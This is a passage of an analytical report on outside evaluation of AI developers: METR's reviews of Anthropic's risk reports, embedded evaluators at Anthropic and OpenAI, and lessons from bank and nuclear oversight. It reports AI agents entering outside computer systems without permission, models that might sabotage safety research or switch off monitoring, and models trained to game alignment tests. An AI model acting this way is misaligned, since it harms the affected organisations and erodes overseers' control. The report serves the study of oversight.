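If people noticed only half of such incidents, the 0.6 would become 0.8, and the suspicion would fall only to about 4 per cent. METR's verdict depended partly on this kind of evidence. It wrote in March that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

METR's grades do not distinguish well between a weak case and a weak conclusion. METR calls an issue critical only if it makes METR disagree with the main conclusion. The main conclusions of the March report and the updated May report therefore received the same grades (significant issues in the reasoning, sufficient information and overall agreement), even though METR thought much less of the case Anthropic made in the second.

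METR later had much more internal data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026. METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### What METR had to take on trust

Even with confidential material, METR could not check everything that Anthropic told it. The main examples are:

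- **Computing power (October 2025).** Anthropic estimated how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, adjusted for better training methods. This helped to rule out a sudden jump in ability. METR learned something of the method but could not directly verify the figures.
- **Complaints by staff (October 2025).** METR asked whether any employee had reported wrongdoing connected with the risk report. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of breaches of its safety policy relating to sabotage.
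- **Training tasks (March 2026).** Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for any that rewarded a model for seeking power. The scan failed on 4 per cent of them, and Anthropic told METR that a basic human review had found these no more worrying than the rest. METR then downgraded its objection from significant to minor.
- **The staff survey (May 2026).** METR saw only summaries of the conversations with the five employees, though it had no particular reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard.
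- **The August report (October 2026).** METR had no access to further records or staff with which to check what Anthropic had written.

Anthropic's private answers usually made METR less worried, and METR dropped or softened several objections after hearing them. In one case, Anthropic told METR that an experiment on whether Opus 4.6 could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed had a flawed method and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

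### What four agreements say about impartiality

METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion in all four reviews. This is little evidence either way about its impartiality, because an impartial examiner looking at safe models and a lenient examiner looking at dangerous ones would both have agreed. Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens wouldn't settle the question either, because even if the risk in each of the four reviews had been 5 per cent, which is too high to call very low, there would be an 81 per cent chance that no catastrophe occurred.

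The disagreements are more informative. In May METR said publicly that Anthropic, whose cooperation it needed, had miscounted its own survey and had not made an adequate case. METR could have avoided most of the embarrassment, because it expected Anthropic to correct the count and had already written an updated review without that complaint. Instead it published both versions and recommended that readers use the original, more critical one. An examiner mainly concerned with pleasing Anthropic would probably have published only the updated version.

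However, four reviews of one company by one examiner are a small sample, and Anthropic volunteered for all of them. A developer that expects a bad verdict is less likely to ask for a review, so the published record may make both developers and examiners look better than they are. Anthropic also had the right to veto at least the last three reviews. During the two spring reviews, it allowed METR to say publicly that they were under way, so people could have noticed if either had never appeared.

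A company also loses less by accepting criticism of its reasoning than by accepting a finding that its model is too dangerous to use. METR has not yet published such a finding about Anthropic, so nobody knows how either organization would behave if METR reached one.

The two organisations also have personal ties. Holden Karnofsky, whose former organisation Open Philanthropy had supported the research centre where METR began, co-wrote Anthropic's pilot report with three others. A reader might reasonably want to know this, though it is not evidence that METR reviewed the report leniently.

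### Investigating an incident

During security tests in 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. An examiner who investigates such an event must first establish the facts, because the developer may not yet understand what happened and there is usually no finished argument to criticise.

METR published a proposal on 28 July for how outside researchers could investigate a model's behaviour. It set out the questions a thorough investigation should answer, the access it might require and how investigators should share their findings. A full investigation, which would trace the behaviour to its origins in training and judge the developer's planned fix, could take weeks or months.

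The three outside researchers who investigated OpenAI's agents in August had only six days on site. That may be enough time to reconstruct much of what a group of agents did, but probably not to find the cause in the training process and test whether a repair works, which METR itself counts among the most important parts of an investigation. A short investigation does, however, let the public learn something while the event still matters. In this case METR could also use what it had learned elsewhere. On 30 September its president testified at a Senate subcommittee hearing on attacks by AI agents. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) discussed the OpenAI incident and similar patterns across the industry, and stressed that policymakers need reliable facts about how AI systems have behaved.

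METR also has a personal connection to OpenAI's leadership. Ajeya Cotra, a member of METR's technical staff, is married to Paul Christiano. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) described him in November as a current member of OpenAI's board. This affects how independent METR appears when it investigates OpenAI, whether or not Cotra was involved in the work.

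### The inquiry at Anthropic

Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own on 30 July. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) said that the company was analysing them and planned to work with METR on an independent review. METR's list of posts up to 5 November includes no findings from such a review. The list also omits the August investigation at OpenAI, so their absence does not show that METR abandoned the work or found nothing.

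The planned review helped uncover another incident before METR published anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found the first three incidents by using AI agents to search about 141,000 test transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, staff found a group that the search had missed, including one that led them to a fourth incident.

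Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, about 2 per cent, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. It was far more thorough than the first search, but Anthropic was relying on its own model to find misconduct by its own models. METR had recommended in March that Anthropic use several models for important reviews, so that a blind spot in one would matter less. An outside investigator who reads only the transcripts Claude flagged will not see any incidents that Claude missed.

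The fourth incident happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the model that METR reviewed in March and May. Anthropic found it only in August, so METR did not know about it when it judged the model's risk. The incident doesn't overturn either verdict, because both concerned catastrophes. METR had also cited a lack of major incidents in the model's public use, and this one happened in a test. But Anthropic had gone seven months without noticing that one of its models had broken into a real system. In October 2025, METR had advised Anthropic to put more effort into gathering and documenting incidents, so that reviewers could give more weight to its claims of having found none.

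## Examiners who work inside the company

An examiner who starts work after the company has written its report can easily miss whatever the company missed, as METR did with the break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Embedded evaluators have a better chance of finding what the company missed, but they also have more time to become attached to the people they are judging.

### METR's team at Anthropic

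On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had begun working inside the company. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported that they had received company computers, office space and internal tools on a par with those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or, in most cases, the architecture of Anthropic's models.

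Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the six as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk. An employee can therefore answer a question from METR unless it touches one of the excluded subjects. The six may not pass what they learn to the rest of METR. Anthropic says other organisations cannot use the team to obtain information about the company, its customers or its partners, according to the Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

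Anthropic hopes to eventually host several evaluators with this level of access, each publishing its own analysis of the company's risks and important decisions. If two teams saw the same evidence and disagreed, readers would learn how much the conclusions depend on who does the evaluation.

The reports on Anthropic that METR published over the next five weeks all came from earlier work. The review of 20 October was started before the new terms existed and was done without the new access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November, but Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, described it as separate from the embedded evaluators, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues,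 2026), published on 20 November, reported METR's tests of models already on public sale. None of these reports shows how METR will use its freedom to publish from inside the company.

The review of 20 October suggests what closer access might reveal. METR agreed that the risk from misaligned models was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or training. The internal version of Anthropic's report contained real examples of worrying behaviour and of how the monitoring had responded. According to 春夏冬, after reading them METR thought that the monitoring was weaker than the public version implied, and that two of the ways a model might sabotage safety research were more likely. Anthropic had selected these examples, but the embedded team may be able to look for its own.

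### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors in September, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported. In November it gave each of its four assessors a separate task:

- **Apollo Research** will test four claims about models subverting OpenAI's control: that training did not encourage it, that demanding tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.
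- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks. METR sets its own priorities within that run. The two organisations still had to agree on the scope of a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.
- **Transluce** will judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. It cannot tell the public its results for models that OpenAI uses only internally. The two plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027.
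- **Goodfire** will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. thezvi relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. But OpenAI conceded in a footnote that METR's task was narrower than the survey of misalignment METR had proposed in October. thezvi noticed that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord, without mentioning Sam Altman's pledge of employee-like access.

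The pilots are also short, at six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September by the AI governance research centre GovAI, recommends that embedded assessments be continuous and produce detailed reports at least every quarter. The pilots are closer to long visits. OpenAI calls the pilots a first phase and says it expects to deepen these relationships.

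### What evaluators can learn by staying

An embedded evaluator can follow a decision while the company is still making it. Suppose a safety team asks at a meeting to delay a launch so that a test can be repeated, and managers decide to go ahead. The final report may correctly state that the model passed the original test. An evaluator who was at the meeting would also know that the people who ran the test did not trust it. Someone reading the documents six months later might never learn that anyone had asked for a delay.

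Short visits leave little time to find out which records matter. OpenAI gave the outside researchers investigating the Hugging Face attack two days on site, then invited them back twice, for six days in all. According to Mother Jones, the researchers had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Evaluators who already knew OpenAI's systems and staff could have read more of the important records themselves.

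Evaluators who stay also hear doubts that employees would not put in writing. METR saw only summaries of Anthropic's conversations with the five employees who had given alarming answers in its staff survey. An evaluator working near them could have asked them directly whether they had really changed their minds or were just tired of the question.

Some problems go unreported because everyone at the company is used to them. Engineers who see the same false alarm every morning may dismiss it without reading it, while a newcomer is more likely to ask what would happen if it were real. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that employees, in turn, help outsiders find blind spots of their own.

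Good behaviour is also harder to stage for months than for a day. A developer could tidy up before a visit, as the factories in Gujarat could, but it would have to change how it works to deceive a competent evaluator who came in every day. This matters because, as GovAI argues, much of the risk depends on how developers use and govern their models internally. GovAI wants embedded assessments to begin with the monitoring of internal AI agents, the security controls and permissions that limit those agents, and model alignment.

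### How closeness can bend judgment

Friendly contact with a company's staff can be enough to capture an evaluator, and bribes or threats are rarely needed. An evaluator who eats lunch with the safety team for months learns how hard the team works and how often managers turn down its requests for more staff. If the evaluator later finds that the team overlooked something important, the failure may seem more forgivable than it would to a stranger. The evaluator may also soften the criticism to avoid embarrassing people who have been helpful and kind.

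The evidence on factory auditors supports this worry without proving it, and nobody has yet compared embedded AI evaluators with evaluators who stay outside.

Evaluators and developers may also share assumptions from the start. Clubic reported that critics who question METR's independence point to the roots it shares with Anthropic in the AI safety movement. People from that movement have often thought for years about models that deceive their developers, which makes them good at finding such models. But if both sides have always considered another danger unlikely, neither will think to question that assumption. This mistake would not come from friendship, and replacing one METR employee with another would not correct it.

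The confidentiality barrier around the METR team could make capture worse. The team's six members can discuss confidential evidence freely with Anthropic's staff but not with most of their METR colleagues. After some months, the only people able to challenge their reading of that evidence may be one another and the employees of the company they are examining.

Career hopes may influence embedded evaluators more than other evaluators, because the company's managers see their work every day and can offer them jobs with much higher pay. OpenAI has included disclosures of conflicts and "cool off periods" in its protocols for embedded assessments. In other fields, a cooling-off period usually means that examiners must wait before joining a company they have examined. A long enough wait makes a job offer less tempting, though it may also discourage talented people from becoming evaluators.

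The evaluator's employer can also fear losing the evaluator's place inside the company. In the model of a selfish examiner, embedding raises V, the value of the relationship, because access close to an employee's is more valuable to an evaluator than a chance to test finished models. The confidentiality rules lower q, the chance that someone exposes a slanted report, because few outsiders can see the evidence needed to check it. Both changes increase the temptation to slant the report, unless the agreement makes the evaluator hard to dismiss.

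### Resident examiners at banks

Anthropic defends embedded evaluators by comparing them to bank examiners. A bank knows its own risks better than any outsider does, so regulators place examiners inside the largest banks to notice dangerous risk-taking before it harms the public. Anthropic concedes that the comparison is imperfect.

American bank supervision shows how examiners can be captured even when they work for the state. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises several of the country's largest banks, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to study what had gone wrong in its supervision before the financial crisis. Beim's team interviewed about two dozen people at the Fed. Its confidential report, later made public, described supervisors who deferred too much to banks and staff who were afraid to contradict their superiors. One person told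 the team that within three weeks on the job, "I saw the capture set in".

Beim recommended that the Fed recruit people who would challenge accepted views, even if some of them were disruptive. He relied on interviews from after a disaster, when people may have been looking for an explanation, and did not compare resident examiners with examiners who worked elsewhere. His study therefore cannot show how much of the deference came from working inside the banks and how much from the Fed's own culture.

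Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, joined the New York Fed in late 2011 as one of a new group of specialist examiners and worked inside the investment bank Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. The Fed dismissed her in May 2012. She sued, alleging that her superiors had pressed her to change this finding and dismissed her because she refused.

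Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, and in 2014 the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published parts of them. In one recording, a Fed official told Goldman's staff not to mistake the examiners' questions for criticism. The Fed rejected the allegations about its supervision and said it had dismissed Segarra only for her performance. A federal judge threw out her lawsuit in 2014 on legal grounds, without a trial, so no court decided whose account of the dismissal was right.

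If Segarra's account is correct, the pressure came from her own superiors, not directly from Goldman. The same could happen at METR. Its six employees at Anthropic work for METR's leaders, who also need Anthropic's cooperation for other projects, so even a team member who stayed fully independent of Anthropic might have a cautious manager.

### Inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also stations inspectors alongside the people they inspect. It began its resident inspector programme in the late 1970s and expanded it after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. At least two inspectors normally work full time at each nuclear power plant. Federal rules require the operator to give them office space and "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". The operator must not warn its staff that an inspector has arrived unless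 the inspector asks it to.

The NRC normally limits inspectors to seven years at one plant. The limit interrupts friendships and brings in someone not yet used to the plant's habits, but every departing inspector takes away years of knowledge about the plant. Seven years would be a very long posting in AI, since METR's founder left OpenAI to begin this work only in 2022. If METR replaced two of the six every year, nobody would stay longer than three years and most of the team would always know the company, though each replacement would add another person who knows Anthropic's secrets.

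Even well-protected inspectors can overlook a serious problem. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a large cavity in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The NRC had stationed inspectors at the plant for years. Its own review found that inspectors had known about the boric acid deposits but had not understood how serious they were.

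Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors have a legal basis for their work that METR lacks:

| | US bank examiners | US nuclear resident inspectors | METR's team at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects them | The regulator | The regulator | Anthropic selected METR |
| Basis of access | Law | Law | Agreement with Anthropic |
| Response to a serious danger | The regulator can order changes or impose fines | The regulator can order a shutdown | METR can publish its findings |
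| Are findings public? | Mostly not | Mostly | Yes, subject to redactions |

A bank cannot lawfully turn away its examiners, but Anthropic admits METR voluntarily and could legally decline to renew the arrangement. METR also cannot order Anthropic to repair a safeguard or stop using a model. The most important difference between METR's work and that of regulators is that regulators can impose changes a company would not accept voluntarily.

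METR has one advantage over bank examiners, whose reports on individual banks are normally confidential. METR can publish, so other researchers, journalists and legislators can criticise its reasoning, and it could damage its public reputation by overlooking something. This partly makes up for its lack of legal power, provided the report contains enough evidence for others to assess its reasoning.

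### Employees as sources

Employees can tell an evaluator where to look only if they feel safe speaking. OpenAI has approved certain employees to talk to Apollo Research. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people it has not approved.

Apollo also cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo could report this if it found the gap in the logs. Otherwise it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions.

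The rule has a reasonable purpose, because employees can be mistaken or repeat rumours. But if Apollo asked OpenAI to confirm the gap, it would reveal that somebody had mentioned it, and OpenAI might guess who. An engineer who foresees this may say nothing. Anthropic's advice to treat METR's team like colleagues is more generous, though a worried employee may want to know whether a manager will hear about the conversation.

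OpenAI dismissed three safety employees in October 2026, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. thezvi reports that all three had been closely involved in METR's work on the Hugging Face attack.

Balesni wrote that, in his last week at OpenAI, he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why these talks were necessary, since Altman had already promised access like an employee's, and he said that nobody had a good answer. He also wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders.

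OpenAI disputed this account. It told CNBC that its coming work with evaluators would build on existing collaboration with METR and Redwood Research, and it said publicly that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. The two sides' public statements do not establish why OpenAI dismissed the three. Both accounts may be partly true, because an employee could break a genuine confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something useful. Whichever account is right, OpenAI's remaining employees now have reason to check the rules before speaking to an assessor.

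In November, all three criticised OpenAI's new programme as a retreat from Altman's promise and said its structure made it easy for the company to hide things. They know the company well, but they are also in a dispute with it.

### Whether six people are enough

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He welcomed METR's access but expected the team to spend most of its time just keeping up with internal reviews, training records and incident reports. In his experience, small audit teams find real problems in the areas they reach but can say little about the rest. He thought the comparison with banking was unfavorable to Anthropic, because large banks host whole teams of examiners, who rotate and can draw on decades of earlier examinations.

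A rough calculation supports him. Six people working 40 hours a week have 240 hours between them. If they spend half that time reading, at ten minutes per document, they can read 720 documents a week. A company of 3,000 people who each write one relevant document per working day would produce 15,000 a week. The team would read less than 5 per cent of them and have only 120 hours left for interviews and experiments.

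A few questions examined in depth may be worth more than a shallow look at everything. Two employees from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and, according to METR, found a number of new vulnerabilities. Two people were enough because they only had to show that a model could get past the monitoring, not understand the whole company, and each successful attack was evidence that a model could.

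Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) builds a method on this idea. A developer states specific claims about safety, and the evaluators try to verify or falsify them. If a developer claims that its models have never attempted subversion during internal use, a small team can refute the claim by finding a single case. To confirm it, the team would have to search an enormous number of records and trust its search method.

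Random samples can help when examiners cannot check every decision. If METR drew 60 of a company's decisions at random and found that it had followed its safety rules in all of them, METR could say with 95 per cent confidence that the company broke the rules in no more than about 5 per cent of its decisions. Six people could review that many, but they would need a complete list to draw from and could easily miss a single disastrous violation.

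The argument for depth also depends on the evaluators choosing the questions, since a company that chooses them can steer even a thorough team away from its weakest safeguards. At OpenAI, METR sets its own priorities, but only within one training run. Apollo has agreed on four claims with the company and can list in its reports any questions it could not assess.

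## Advising a developer and judging it

An outsider who finds a fault in an unreleased model does the most good by reporting it at once, while the developer can still fix it. The developer may then ask the same outsider to judge the repaired model. If the repair followed the outsider's advice, the outsider is partly judging its own work. Financial auditors mostly examine a year that has already ended, whereas an AI evaluator often examines a product that will soon change, partly because of what the evaluator found.

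METR has already both advised a developer and judged it. According to METR, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring in early 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities. Any repairs that followed were partly METR's work, and in October METR reviewed a risk report that described how the monitoring had performed. METR judged the monitoring weaker than Anthropic's public version of the report implied, so its earlier advice does not seem to have made it lenient. The same may soon happen at OpenAI, where METR helped to find holes in the monitoring in October and now plans to assess it.

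### What accountants call self-review

The IESBA, which sets international ethics rules for accountants, defines a self-review threat as the danger that accountants will not properly evaluate earlier work they now have to rely on, whether they or a colleague at the same firm did it. Even an honest accountant who once valued a factory at $10 million will find it hard to set that figure aside when looking at new evidence.

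An audit firm can sometimes reduce the threat at a small private client by using different staff for the two jobs. IESBA considers no safeguard sufficient at a "public interest entity", such as a company listed on a stock exchange, so the firm must refuse any service that might create the threat. Auditors may still give advice about issues that come up during the audit, such as weak financial controls, as long as they leave the decisions to the company's managers.

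The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the collapse of Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen. Section 201 bars audit firms from selling most kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the banned services include bookkeeping, valuations, the design of financial information systems and outsourced internal auditing, but firms can still sell them to companies they do not audit.

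The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, had argued in an earlier proposal that auditors are not independent if they audit their own work, act as the client's management or become its advocate. After the Act passed, the SEC tightened its rules by adopting *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence*. Its guidance, which the accounting firm PwC reproduces, states, "There is not a cure for prohibited services." A firm that has supplied one cannot restore its independence for that year by auditing the accounts again.

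The ban limits how much auditors can help fix a client's weaknesses, even though they learn a great deal about them. It also leaves companies with fewer auditors to choose from. When the SEC later relaxed some of its independence rules, it admitted that a company sometimes cannot replace its auditor in practice, because every other qualified firm also has a disqualifying tie. This can happen even in accounting, which has far more qualified people than AI evaluation does.

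### METR's review of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a language model that anyone can download and modify. OpenAI can't recall such a model or add safeguards to the copies people already have, so it wanted to know beforehand what a determined attacker could turn the model into. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI retrained the model to stop refusing dangerous requests and to become as capable as possible in biology and hacking. OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. It wanted to see how close the retrained model came to "High", the level at which OpenAI considers a model to significantly increase existing risks of severe harm.

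OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to comment on this method. METR (2025) recounts that the reviewers received an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from o4-mini, another OpenAI model that the company had already retrained in this way. OpenAI limited the review to recommendations relevant to catastrophic risk that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent.

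Several of METR's recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's o3 model had beaten the experts on all four biology tests except this one, so a model's ProtocolQA score could decide whether OpenAI classed the model as High. The table gives METR's account of what happened to the six urgent recommendations.

| Recommendation | OpenAI's response | METR's classification |
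|---|---|---|
| Check that ProtocolQA gives reliable results | Fixed problems that had inflated scores and retested all models | Implemented |
| Train on biology data more like ProtocolQA | Added laboratory procedures into which o3 had inserted errors | Implemented |
| Plot how biology and hacking scores change with more computing power during the test | Provided this for one evaluation | Implemented |
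| State the imagined attacker's skills, data and computing power | Defined them in the paper | Implemented |
| Separate refusals from real inability | Published results for a version trained only to stop refusing | Implemented |
| Give clear criteria for "High" | Described a "holistic process" and kept its thresholds private | Partly addressed |

METR counted eight of the full 17 recommendations as implemented, while OpenAI, according to METR, counted nine. The difference may be the criteria for "High", which OpenAI listed as implemented in the model card, a document describing the model and its tests. METR's count was fairly generous. It had asked for plots for both biology and hacking, and it counted that recommendation as implemented even though it credited OpenAI with plotting only one evaluation. OpenAI claimed to have added plots for both.

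OpenAI acted on 11 of the reviewers' 22 recommendations and published its reasons for declining three urgent ones. Those three apparently came from reviewers other than METR, since METR considered all of its own urgent recommendations at least partly addressed. One was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real laboratory work imperfectly, whereas METR was asking for more work on it. OpenAI kept the test, arguing that it measured something the others missed.

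METR reviewed OpenAI's method, made suggestions and checked whether OpenAI had followed them. It endorsed neither the release nor OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss fell short of High, and stated that it had not assessed the model's overall abilities or the merits of releasing it. It could hardly have confirmed the conclusion, because OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds in advance but didn't reveal them.

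This mostly kept METR from reviewing its own work, since it never judged the finished model. But it is easier to judge whether a developer followed advice than whether the advice was good enough, and an adviser has less reason to question its own advice. OpenAI could have implemented all 17 recommendations and still missed a dangerous ability that none of the reviewers had thought of.

SecureBio came closer to self-review because it both advised on the method and tested the retrained model. It found the model generally more capable than DeepSeek's R1-0528 but less capable than o3. If the retraining had failed to bring out the model's full ability, SecureBio's results would also have understated the risk, and SecureBio could not have said so without questioning a method it had advised on. There is no sign that this happened.

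### Which version the verdict covers

METR commented on a method that OpenAI had tried on o4-mini. OpenAI then ran its experiments on a near-final version of gpt-oss and released a slightly later one. Wallace and colleagues considered the two gpt-oss versions similar in ability, but warned that the figures from the experiments were not exactly comparable with those in the model card. The difference between the versions was probably harmless in this case.

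Version drift is the gap between the model an examiner tested and the model people use. It can matter much more than it did for gpt-oss. A late round of training might make a model more persistent at finding ways around obstacles. Developers also change the system around a model, for example by giving it internet access or loosening a filter. A developer's employees may use a new version for weeks before any outsider sees it.

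A verdict should therefore name the exact version it covers and the tools and safeguards that came with it. A developer could identify the version by a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the model's weights. Changing even one weight would almost certainly change the hash. Comparing hashes would show whether two copies were identical without revealing the weights, but not whether a difference mattered.

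A verdict also needs a limit on how long it applies. METR's verdict on GPT-5 also covered further small improvements on similar models. When OpenAI built GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR checked whether the new model fell within that scope. It found no changes in the model's design, training incentives or access to tools that seemed critical to risk. It estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 minutes to almost six hours, and considered this in line with the existing trend.

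This spares the examiner a full evaluation every time a developer makes a small change, but many small changes can add up to a large one. If each new version can handle tasks 20 per cent longer than the last, the length roughly doubles after four versions. An examiner can guard against this by comparing each version with the last one it fully evaluated, and by setting a date when the old verdict expires regardless of what the developer has changed. The examiner can measure a time horizon itself, but it usually has to ask the developer whether the training has changed.

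Some verdicts become outdated when other companies release new models. SecureBio compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most capable openly downloadable model at the time. Two strong rivals, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out before OpenAI had finished its assessment. OpenAI tested them itself and concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance what such models could already do in biology. The new rivals strengthened the case for releasing gpt-oss, although they did not make it any safer.

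### Training towards the examiner's tests

Helpful advice can also spoil the tests. An examiner who wants a fault fixed will usually show the developer the cases where the model failed. If the developer trains the model on those cases, the model may pass them next time without becoming much safer elsewhere. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report results on alignment tests, but that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them.

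Suppose an examiner has 200 scenarios that tempt a model to switch off its monitoring, and the model does so in 40. The examiner gives the developer a random half of the scenarios and keeps the other half secret, so each half contains about 20 failures. The developer trains the model until it fails only one of the 100 scenarios it was given. If the model now fails three of the secret scenarios, the repair seems to work in general. If it fails 18, the model has mostly learned to pass the scenarios it trained on and is hardly safer than before. If the examiner had handed over all 200, it could not tell these outcomes apart, because the model would do well on every scenario in either case.

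OpenAI held back tests in its gpt-oss experiments, though for a different purpose. It trained the model on high-school and college hacking challenges and kept the professional ones for the final evaluation. It was trying to make the model as dangerous as possible, so scores on challenges the model had already seen would have overstated the danger. OpenAI also built a new biology test from 52 laboratory procedures that scientists had used themselves and that were not available online. These precautions make the scores more informative, but OpenAI both trained the model and controlled the tests. When a developer wants to show that a model is safe, an outsider should control the tests.

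Even a secret test becomes less reliable if the developer keeps learning its scores. If ten versions of a model each have a 10 per cent chance of failing any given scenario, the best of them on a set of 100 will fail only about six on average, through luck. A developer that releases this version can truthfully report six failures, although the version is no safer than the other nine. The examiner has to use fresh scenarios for the final verdict or limit how many versions it scores.

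Keeping the scenarios secret is also hard when the model runs on the developer's computers, because the developer can usually record every question the examiner sends. The examiner needs an agreement that the developer will not save the questions or use them in training, and some way to check that the developer complies.

Keeping test scenarios secret makes the examiner less useful as an adviser. An engineer who learns only that the model failed 18 scenarios has little information about what to fix. The examiner can describe the fault in general terms, for instance that the model tends to switch off monitoring when it is short of time. It can also share a few examples that it will never use again. The developer can then look for the cause, and the examiner can still test whether the repair worked.

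### Lending a name

OpenAI wrote in its launch announcement, *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), that "three independent expert groups" had reviewed its method and that it had adopted many of their recommendations. Three sentences later, it wrote that the findings had informed its decision to release the models. The announcement omitted that METR had not considered whether OpenAI should release them. In the model card, OpenAI wrote that the reviewers' task was to "review and validate" the method, which sounds closer to approval than anything METR later wrote.

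OpenAI did not claim that METR had approved the release, and it deserves credit for publishing some of the advice it had declined. But many readers of a product announcement will remember only that independent experts checked the safety work. METR published its own summary on 23 October, eleven weeks after the launch, when people had already downloaded the model.

METR had worried about such misunderstandings for some time. In an online discussion in 2024, its staff explained that they had written *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* partly because people believed METR officially oversaw all the leading developers and would warn the public of anything really concerning. METR had no such role, so people who believed this would have taken its silence as good news, and its staff did not want to accidentally make companies look safer than they were.

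An examiner can reduce this risk by agreeing in advance on one or two sentences that the developer must use whenever it mentions the review. For gpt-oss, these sentences might have been: "METR suggested improvements to our method. It did not assess whether the model is safe to release." The examiner could also insist on publishing its own summary on launch day. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that readers need not rely on the evaluators' judgment and can notice when a company has picked an overly friendly evaluator. A developer would then gain less from using an examiner's name.

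### Whether the adviser should also be the judge

The best argument for letting examiners advise developers is that their advice gets mistakes fixed. METR's comments helped OpenAI correct a biology test that had overstated what models could do, and METR's questions to Anthropic in 2025 led the company to find evidence against one of its own claims. Those mistakes would have lasted longer if METR had stayed silent until its final report. OpenAI could also act on most of METR's urgent recommendations before launching the model, whereas a critical verdict afterwards could not have undone the release.

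Expertise is scarce too. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. An expert who discovers a new kind of failure may be one of the few people able to test a fix, and a rule like section 201 could exclude that person when the developer most needs a competent judge.

The argument for keeping evaluators at a distance from developers is that people defend their own advice. In the laboratory experiments on bias, people who had advised one side of a negotiation could not value the company impartially afterwards. An evaluator who proposed a fix has a stake in its success and may also find it hard to judge that fix impartially. The developer can also make criticism awkward by replying that it did exactly what the evaluator asked.

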